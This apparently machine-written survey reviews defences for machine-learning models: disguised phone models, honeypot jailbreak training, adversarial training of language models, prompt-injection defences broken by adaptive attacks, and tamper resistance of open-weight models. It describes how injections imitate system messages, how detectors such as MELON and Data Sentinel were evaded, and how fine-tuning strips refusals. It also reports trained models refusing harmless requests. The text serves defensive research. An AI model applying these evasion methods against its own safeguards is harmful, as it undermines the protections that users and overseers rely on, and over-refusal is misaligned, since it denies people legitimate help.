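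Zhou and colleagues used a tool to disguise ten models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin-cancer classifier from real apps. Before the models were disguised, three conversion tools and a program that reads the model file could each extract nine or ten of them. An attack that searches online for a similar public model found the right one for eight. After the tool applied all five of its disguises, all of these methods failed on every model. The disguised models gave the same answers as before, took about 1% longer and used about 20% more memory.

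This evaluation tested only whether existing, unmodified tools could read the disguised models. Zhou and colleagues expect reverse engineering to take "significant manual effort", but they had nobody try it, so the evaluation doesn't show how long a person who knew about the disguise would need. They acknowledge that the disguise does not protect against an attacker who only sends queries. The next year, some of the same researchers wrote that disguised models were still exposed to attack. In *Model-less Is the Best Model*, Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2024) instead replaced the model file with ordinary program code.

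Any such disguise has a basic weakness: the phone must still perform the correct calculation, so an attacker can record what the program does while it runs. *DynaMO* (2024) tests an attack of this type and proposes a new disguise to resist it, but the attack still recovered 52.52% of the weights correctly. A recording tool can work on many apps, even though their random names differ. Since every user of an app has the same model, one person who extracts it can give it to everyone else.

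### What cryptographers proved impossible

Cryptographers use "obfuscation" to mean something much stronger, with a mathematical guarantee. In the ideal version, virtual black-box obfuscation, people who have a program's scrambled code can learn nothing from it that they could not learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can do this for every program.

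In their proof, Barak and colleagues construct programs whose code always reveals a fact that ordinary queries do not. Program C contains two long secret numbers, a and b. It outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input and outputs 1 if that program outputs b when given a. People who can only run C will almost certainly never guess a, so they cannot distinguish C from a program that always outputs 0. But people who have C's code can give it to D, however scrambled it is, and D will output 1. Barak and colleagues complete the proof by combining C and D into a single program.

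The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not show that neural networks are impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that the scrambled versions of two equally large programs with identical behaviour look alike. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve it under well-studied assumptions, though far too slowly for use on a phone. ModelObfuscator has no such guarantee, and the evidence for its security is that the tools its developers tried failed against it.

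Even perfect obfuscation would leave an attacker with black-box access, and on a phone the attacker can send unlimited queries without the developer noticing.

### Honeypot answers from language models

Attackers who automate the search for jailbreaks usually rely on a judge, a second model that scores each answer for harmfulness, to tell them which attempts worked. They then keep improving the prompts that score well. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) try to make these scores unreliable. They train a language model so that, if its refusals fail, it tends to produce a honeypot, an answer that looks harmful to a judge but contains no usable help. One example is a set of malware instructions that starts by telling the user to tap the Ctrl key three times.

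The training penalises both genuinely harmful answers and honeypots, but it treats honeypots as the lesser failure. For each harmful request, it compares one answer of each kind using

loss = −log σ(β · [s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m])

Here s is the model's average log-probability for the words of an answer, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and m set the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the honeypot becomes more likely than the harmful answer.

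The honeypots misled standard judges, which together flagged 90.6% of them, compared with 93.3% of genuinely harmful answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, people rated the usefulness of the honeypots at 1.50 and the harmful answers at 3.38.

Simko and colleagues added honeypots to two existing defences. Threshold training makes harmful answers unlikely, and circuit breaking disrupts the internal activity that leads to them. The adaptive attacker was a language model that learned by trial and error to rewrite requests, rewarded by a judge's scores. The table shows the attacker's success rate averaged over four judges, and its success rate according to the strictest one, which looks for usable help and is told to watch for honeypots.

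| Model and defence | Average, without honeypots | Average, with honeypots | Strictest judge, without | Strictest judge, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B, threshold | 78.6% | 59.9% | 58.1% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breaking | 47.4% | 54.6% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, threshold | 74.0% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, circuit breaking | 72.8% | 55.1% | 44.4% | 8.3% |

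Honeypots helped in three of the four cases and made the fourth worse. In all four cases, they also lowered the average success rate of a white-box attack that adjusts the model's numerical representation of the prompt. They did not consistently help against an attacker who optimises directly for genuinely harmful answers and so does not need a judge.

Simko and colleagues argue that honeypots make misuse harder, because attackers need better judges or human reviewers. They did not measure the added time or money, but their results allow a rough estimate of the reading involved. Suppose an attacker reads every answer that HarmBench, one of the standard judges, marks as harmful. For Qwen-3 with circuit breaking, honeypots raise the number of answers to read for each usable one from about 1.5 to more than 6. With threshold training, the number falls slightly, from 1.2 to 1.0. The estimate is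 rough because the judges may not flag the same answers. When they grouped answers by the scores of another judge, StrongREJECT, Simko and colleagues found that honeypots made successful jailbreaks less useful at every score level.

Any attacker who used a judge that reliably detected honeypots would regain the feedback that the defence hides. The strictest judge in the experiment is free to download, but it is slower than the others and still misclassified 36.1% of honeypots as usable help.

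### Delay as a security goal

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should be secret, because users can easily replace it. Athalye and colleagues similarly want machine learning developers to assume that attackers know a model's design and training method and can send it queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one, they write, the robustness "has not increased".

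That is correct about robustness, but how much effort an attack takes is a separate question. The extra nine seconds hardly matter to someone who needs one altered picture, whereas someone who needs a million different pictures would have to run one computer for 116 days instead of 12, or rent ten computers. A delay can also be enough if the attack loses its value after a certain date, or if the developer can replace the hidden information before attackers find it. A code word hidden in a language model's instructions is much closer to Kerckhoffs's key than the weights are, because the developer can change it at almost no cost. New weights are expensive, and attacks on the old ones may still work on them.

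Among defences that delay attackers, obscuring the gradient can do more harm than disguising a phone model. The developer may lose both an accurate test and the benefit of adversarial training, as happened with k-Winners-Take-All. Before disguising a phone model, a developer can test the original and train it for robustness, so the disguise adds to whatever robustness the model already has.

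## Experiments on language models trained against attacks

Adversarial training made image classifiers more robust, and later attacks have barely reduced that gain. Language models have been harder to protect. Early attempts to train them against attacks achieved little. The first method that worked against several kinds of jailbreak appeared in 2024, and stronger attacks have since overcome several later methods.

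### Why text is harder than images

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can't change a token slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness, so the small steps of projected gradient descent don't work on text. The best-known substitute is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. It uses the gradient to pick promising replacements for single tokens, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. Optimising one 20-token string takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Mądry and colleagues needed only 7 steps per attack when they trained on CIFAR-10.

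The attacker also doesn't have to keep changes within a bound ε. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after every pixel has changed by 8/255, but an attacker can completely rewrite a harmful request as a story, a translation or a long conversation without changing its aim. Developers can't list all these versions, so they have to train on a sample of them.

Scoring is difficult too, because somebody has to judge whether a long answer is harmful, whereas an image label is either right or wrong. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models and scored the answers in two ways. A simple rule counted an attack as successful unless the answer was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. By this rule, attacks succeeded 40.8% of the time against Llama-3.1 8B and 16.8% against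 Llama-3 8B. When a language model judged the content instead, the figures were 18.4% and 17.2%. Much of the apparent gap came from punctuation, since the rule missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which made up at least 49 of the 102 "successes" against Llama-3.1. The threshold for harm mattered even more. The language model rated 29.1% of all answers at least partly harmful but only 2.6% fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked either scoring method against human ratings.

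Prompt injections are easier to score, because a program can check, for example, whether an AI agent sent the email the attacker asked for. But the agent can't just refuse, since the user still wants the original task done. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often the injection succeeds, how often the agent finishes the user's task despite an attack, and how often it finishes the task when there is no attack.

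### Training a model to refuse

Most training against jailbreaks lowers a loss with three terms:

loss = −log P(refusal | attacked request) + log P(harmful answer | attacked request) − log P(useful answer | ordinary request)

P is the probability that the model gives to a text. The first term makes refusals more likely, the second makes harmful answers less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. Without the third, a model could score well by refusing everything. The second term has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds cut-offs, so that training stops reducing a term once it is low enough.

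The methods differ mainly in where the attacked requests come from. The simplest is to collect them before training, for instance by having another language model reword harmful requests persuasively. R2D2, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead runs GCG during training, so the attacks adapt as the model's weights change. This took 128 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion weights.

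Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search through tokens by attacking the embeddings directly. Each token's embedding may move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size, and projected gradient descent finds a harmful direction in ten steps. The altered embeddings do not correspond to any text that a user could type, so the method helps only if the robustness carries over to real prompts. In their experiments it did, while fine-tuning with the same loss but no attacks did not improve robustness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why the robustness carries over.

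One embedding attack takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that embedding training takes 299 times less computation over a whole training run. The difference in practice was smaller, at about 13 hours of chip time for embedding training and 128 for R2D2, according to estimates in *MixAT* (2025).

A related method, latent adversarial training, perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its embeddings. MixAT, proposed in the paper of the same name, first rewords a request and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. The table shows the paper's results for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that the model answered.

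| Training | Rewording succeeds | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Stored rewordings | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| GCG during training (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding attacks | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG added | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

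R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but let most rewordings through, while training on stored rewordings did the opposite. The fourth column matters most, because a real attacker can try several methods. MixAT has a large advantage there, and a training run cost only about $11. But the attacks were standard ones, not tuned against MixAT, and its training data included rewordings from the same family as one of the tests.

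These scores are also unstable. With 40 requests, a single request changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, and the paper's text gives MixAT's score as 12.5% instead of 15%. Results differ more for PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request to another. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against embedding training. *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5%, nearly the reverse, for the same two methods on the same base model. Different attack settings or scoring could explain this, but it is a reason not to rank methods by a single attack.

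Some of the robustness comes from refusing too much. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused to tell a story when the request was a plain command, but complied when it was a polite question. It responded to harmful requests in the same way, so its refusals depended partly on grammatical patterns learned from its training data. MixAT has a milder version of the problem on Zephyr, but on Llama-3 8B it cut the share of harmless questions answered from 98% to 40%.

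Circuit breakers also act on the model's internal activity, and their developers trained them on a prepared set of harmful examples. Simko and colleagues combined circuit breakers with honeypots.

### Attackers and defenders that learn together

GCG follows the same procedure throughout training, whereas in self-play the attacker also learns. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a harmful request and then answers it, and a separate reward model scores the answer for safety. Reinforcement learning then updates both roles, making behaviour that scored well more likely.

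This is the min-max game of robust training with a learned attacker. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to anything the attacker can send. However, the reward model determines what counts as safe, so the defender can learn that model's errors. Training may also stop well before it reaches an equilibrium.

The experiments also had a more practical result, which was that training the attacker and defender together made attacks 17.8% more diverse. An attacker that trains against a fixed defender tends to settle on a few tricks that work. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, had less success keeping attacks diverse. They trained an attacker alone at first, then updated attacker and defender in turn. The defender became about as safe as those from competing methods and kept its general abilities, but the variety of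 attacks still collapsed. A defender learns only from the attacks it meets, so this collapse leaves gaps that a different attacker could find.

### What model size and computation contribute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured how model size and the computation used for defence and attack each affect whether attacks succeed. They mostly tested language models that they had turned into classifiers, such as spam filters, because a wrong label clearly shows that an attack has succeeded. The models had between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights, and the main attack was GCG with ten added tokens.

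Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model of one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, a program altered 200 new examples to fool the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given robustness. Attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation,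 whether or not the model had adversarial training.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. The relationship was roughly

attack computation = C × (defence computation)^s

where C is a constant for each model and s is below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, four times as much training would only double the work of an attack. By this measure the attackers gained whenever both sides increased their computation equally. But C was larger for larger models, and if that trend continues, attacking a very large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. That is an extrapolation from spam filters.

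An s below 1 still means that attacks need more computation as training continues, which contradicts the strong version of the criticism. The absolute amounts also favour the defender more than the exponent suggests. On spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the computation of the model's original training cut attack success from 50% to under 10%, against an attacker who could use 0.0001% of that original computation on each email. Attacking a single email took about a tenth as much computation as the entire defence. The comparison would favour the defender less if one string worked on many emails, but Howe and colleagues optimised a new string for each.

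Training used only attack strings placed at the end of the text, and the protection weakened when the attacker put the string elsewhere. When the string was 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. No model kept much when the string came at the start.

### Training against injected instructions

A developer can also train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. StruQ puts reserved markers between the user's instructions and the data, and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the user's part. SecAlign gives the model pairs of answers, one that does the user's task and one that follows an instruction injected into the data, and trains it to prefer the first. Its successor, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained this way. Meta SecAlign's developers reported that only 2% of a fixed set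 of injections succeeded against it on AgentDojo, a test in which agents carry out simulated office tasks.

Google used adversarial training on a commercial model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how they prepared the data for Gemini 2.5:

1. They wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to private information.
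2. They ran automated attacks to find injections that made the model send this information to an attacker, then generated thousands more from the successful ones.
3. They produced a correct answer for each attack, which ignores the injection and completes the user's task, and filtered out any answer that still obeyed the attacker.

They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and added reinforcement learning. They tested it with three attacks adapted to the new model. TAP and actor-critic produce injections in ordinary language, while beam search adds random-looking tokens. Each figure below is the share of test conversations in which the best injection extracted a passport number. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

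| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, and the model's general performance did not noticeably suffer. The training helped least against TAP on the calendar, where it made almost no difference. TAP found its best calendar injection after 2,160 queries against Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0. The two generations of Gemini differ in many ways besides this training, and Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater skill at following instructions helped the attacks written in ordinary language.

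The researchers also show that a fixed test can mislead. A set of 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that without adaptive attacks, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

In the same setting, Shi and colleagues added a one-line warning after the untrusted material, telling the model not to reveal private information. This worked surprisingly well, cutting TAP's success rate on the calendar to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. They caution that the warning probably suits this simple test too well, and that it would hinder users who want the model to share private data with someone they trust.

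### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on twelve published defences. In their developers' own tests, most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that those tests used old prompts or weak searches, and that a proper test needs adaptive attacks.

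The attacks use four versions of the same repeated cycle: propose some inputs, score the results, and use the best ones to make new proposals.

- The gradient attack was GCG, which they tried on only one defence because gradient methods are still unreliable on text.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model made five attempts per session, saw the target's answer and a score after each, and had its weights updated across 32 sessions per target.
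- In the search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier injections, with a limit of 800 queries.
- In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table lists the highest success rate of the automated attacks on each defence. The tests differ, so the figures don't rank the defences.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
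| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

The rise in attack success against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96% is the clearest example of a defence that recognised known injections without learning to resist injections in general. Many successful attacks on the trained models imitated messages from the system that runs the model. The 100% success rate against circuit breakers depends more on the attacker and the scoring. The attacker that Simko and colleagues trained by similar means succeeded less than half as often against Llama-3 8B with circuit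 breakers. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand, so simple scoring errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The secret-knowledge defences are a form of obfuscation. Data Sentinel has a detector model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it. The attacker got past this by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it, so the detector still repeated the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, those calls must come from the material it read. Search attacks on a Llama-3.3 70B agent succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON. With full knowledge of it, the attacker found injections that stayed inactive during the second run, and succeeded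 95% of the time. Keeping the method secret would therefore have stopped only about a fifth of the successful attacks.

People were the most reliable attackers. Contestants and the search attack were both tested on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded on every combination, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the contestants as a group, since up to 500 of them tried each combination and the search ran once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

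### Stored attacks and attacks optimised during training

Nasr and colleagues explain why the trained defences failed by drawing on a lesson from image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks fails as soon as the attacker adapts. Only training that keeps optimising attacks against the current model has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

*MixAT* tested this distinction on language models. When the researchers generated all the attacks on the original model before training, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3 8B. Everything else stayed the same, so this is good evidence that generating fresh attacks during training matters.

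R2D2 and embedding training both optimise attacks during training, but at least one attack still succeeded on 70% or more of requests. He et al. argue that an attacker inside the training loop keeps reusing whichever phrasing works, so thousands of new attacks may train the model against only one weakness. Image classifiers avoid much of this problem because the set of allowed changes is small enough for a gradient search to cover well.

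### Unlimited budgets and actual costs

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computation, and they state that they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. A developer might therefore reply that their results are little evidence of how much effort an attack takes, since a 96% success rate could require ten queries or ten million.

The reply is correct about the success rates, but the paper also reports how many queries the search attack used on AgentDojo, and the counts are small. The medians in the table exclude searches that had not succeeded after 800 queries.

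| Model and added defence | Fixed injections succeed | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B with PIGuard | 0% | 64% | 93 | 38% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 | 66% |

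Meta SecAlign is a fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B, so the first two rows come close to isolating the effect of training. The attacker needed 2.6 times as many queries against the trained model. This contradicts the strong version of the criticism, but 23 extra queries would hardly discourage anyone with an automated attack. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10. Adding PIGuard protected about a third of the cases within the budget, but it also prevented almost half the useful work.

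In the human contest, 11.1% of submissions on one task succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, compared with 0.4% when MELON was also running. An average contestant would have needed about 28 times as many attempts to succeed against MELON. But on another task, PromptGuard seemed to raise the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.3% to 23.8%, which suggests that who took part and how often they resubmitted mattered as much as the defence.

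These counts don't cover circuit breakers or StruQ, which Nasr and colleagues attacked with reinforcement learning on other tests. The developer's reply is still valid for those two defences, since the attacks show that they can fail but not how much work that takes.

### Defences tested since

He and colleagues designed a defence, RETA, to resist adaptive attacks. At each step the model reasons about whether its next action follows from the user's task, rather than whether the text it has just read looks like an injection. An attacker can keep rewording an injection but can't change what the user asked for. To get varied training data, they rewarded an attacking model for successful injections that used strategies unlike its earlier ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train the defending model on these injections.

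Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA, averaging 2.92% on one of the two models tested and 3.75% on the other. This is the best result so far for a trained defence under adaptive attack. It also complicates the lesson about stored attacks, because RETA's attacker worked against a frozen model before the defender's training began, which suggests that the variety of attacks may matter as much as their freshness. However, the result comes from RETA's own developers and from models with only 4 and 8 billion weights, and nobody has yet tested RETA in a contest with hundreds of people.

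In their comparison with older defences on the smaller model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the difference.

In other tests since 2025, defences that rely on the model itself have mostly done badly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that learned from hundreds of rounds of failures. Every defence in which the model had to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it was guarding. The exception was ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easy to write for a known password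 but much harder to write for harmful advice in general.

For agents, the equivalent is to control actions instead of answers. CaMeL, for example, plans the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, so an injection can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left out such systems because the design would have blocked their attacks in most of the chosen tasks, and noted that the approach suits only some kinds of work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking such systems with full knowledge of their rules, and reports that it is still unknown whether they would withstand a strong, optimised attack.

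## Experiments on models whose weights are public

Checks on a model's answers or an agent's actions work only if whoever runs the system keeps them in place. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it without the checks and train it further. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules and input and output filters can't constrain these users. The developer can't watch them, ban them or recall their copies, so the only defence left is whatever the developer built into the weights before release.

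### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Developers then teach it to refuse harmful requests in a much shorter round of training, which changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone who wants to undo the refusals therefore has to change only a habit. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, note that a few steps of fine-tuning can be enough. (A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples.)

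Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to help with harmful requests, with little loss of ability.

### Raising the cost of harmful training

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, made higher costs for the attacker their stated goal. They wanted a model that stays useful for its intended tasks but is so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They distinguish the cost of data, meaning the examples an attacker has to collect, from the cost of computation. For data, they measure the attacker's head start as

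head start = best performance from the released weights − best performance from random weights

with the same examples and the same number of attempts in both cases. A head start of zero is the most a developer can hope for, because an attacker can always throw the released weights away.

The training method has two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer level adjusts the original weights so that the copy does badly on the harmful task even after that fine-tuning, while the original still does well on the intended task.

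Henderson and colleagues tested this method on a very small language model, using professional biographies. The intended task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender with all pronouns replaced. The attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings. With every amount of data tested, the blocked model gave the attacker almost no advantage over training a model from scratch. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough to resist an attacker who took up to 1,000 steps. An older method that simulated no fine-tuning had no effect. The experiment did not measure the cost of computation, and the researchers warn against overconfidence in the method.

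### Simulated attacks on a larger model

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that has already had some dangerous knowledge suppressed, and then solves

outer level: min over θ of λ₁ · E[ L₁(θ′) ] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

inner level: θ′ = θ after 64 steps of fine-tuning that lower the attacker's loss

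Here θ stands for the released weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated attack. L₁ is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and L₂ is low if the released model still handles ordinary text well. E averages over simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. The attacker here changes the weights, unlike the attacker in the objective of Mądry and colleagues, who changes the input.

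The choice of L₁ mattered. When the developer tried to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to raise that loss sharply in the first few steps, and the attacker then quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues did better by training the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over possible next words. After 750 outer steps, the simulated attacker failed throughout its 64 steps.

They then tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Guessing on these questions scores 25%. RMU is an earlier method that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. The last column shows accuracy on other subjects before any attack.

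| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

These averages suggest that TAR gave strong protection, but it also reduced general knowledge by about 11 percentage points. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

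### Retesting the safeguards

Qi and colleagues retested TAR's biosecurity version and another safeguard, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests towards random noise. They used only the kinds of attack that each safeguard's developers had claimed it could resist, and found that small choices in how an evaluator runs the test could reverse the result.

RepNoise's developers had not shuffled the training examples, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, the most harmful run was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model. They also ran each of three 1,000-step attacks on TAR five times, changing only the random choices made during training. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks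 failed completely and the third partly succeeded. The best run of each attack restored biosecurity accuracy to more than 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The extra computation for five runs is a small obstacle for anyone able to run an attack once.

Results also changed with the training software, minor settings and the wording of the test. An early TAR model scored about 25% in the standard question format but over 45% when evaluators used its normal chat format and read its full answers, so it had kept more of the knowledge than the standard test showed.

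Averaging results across attacks can also hide failures. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two restore it to 65%, the average is only 28%, but a real attacker would use one of the two successful attacks. TAR's developers had found that a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute largely defeated it, but this accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks in the version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined. In that version, TAR's developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but in a later version they claim hundreds.

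Qi and colleagues also tested whether the safeguards had removed knowledge or only suppressed it. A model cannot learn dangerous facts from text that contains none, yet training on such text largely restored the TAR model's score. For RepNoise, training on only 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour. TAR's protection seemed to depend partly on further training becoming unstable in its first few steps, a problem similar to the one its developers had chosen L₁ to avoid. This resembles the obfuscated gradients of image classifiers.

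### Broader tests in 2026

Hossain and colleagues compared 21 public models, five of them with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74. The TAR defence lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3 8B by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on general knowledge before the attacks, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

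The defences did better against a weak attacker, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this attacker reached 0.56 against a defence called Booster with its default settings, but only 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues had tuned those settings. At full strength, fine-tuning reached at least 0.82 against every defence in this comparison. Such protection may be useful against accidents, or where a company controls customers' fine-tuning, but someone with a downloaded model can keep training.

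Other papers from 2026 also describe limits to such defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) proposes a new defence but acknowledges that it only slows harmful fine-tuning and protects less well against longer or more aggressive training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that defences based on slowing later training have fundamental limits, and suggests looking to cryptography or changes in model design. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) protects a small, safety-critical part of a model from changes, but its threat model excludes attackers who remove or replace that part.

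### Removing dangerous material before training

Because suppressed knowledge comes back so easily, a developer can instead try to stop the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

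Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered data, then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of biology text. The models substantially resisted the attacks throughout, whereas earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering also passed the test that TAR and RepNoise had failed, because harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the missing knowledge.

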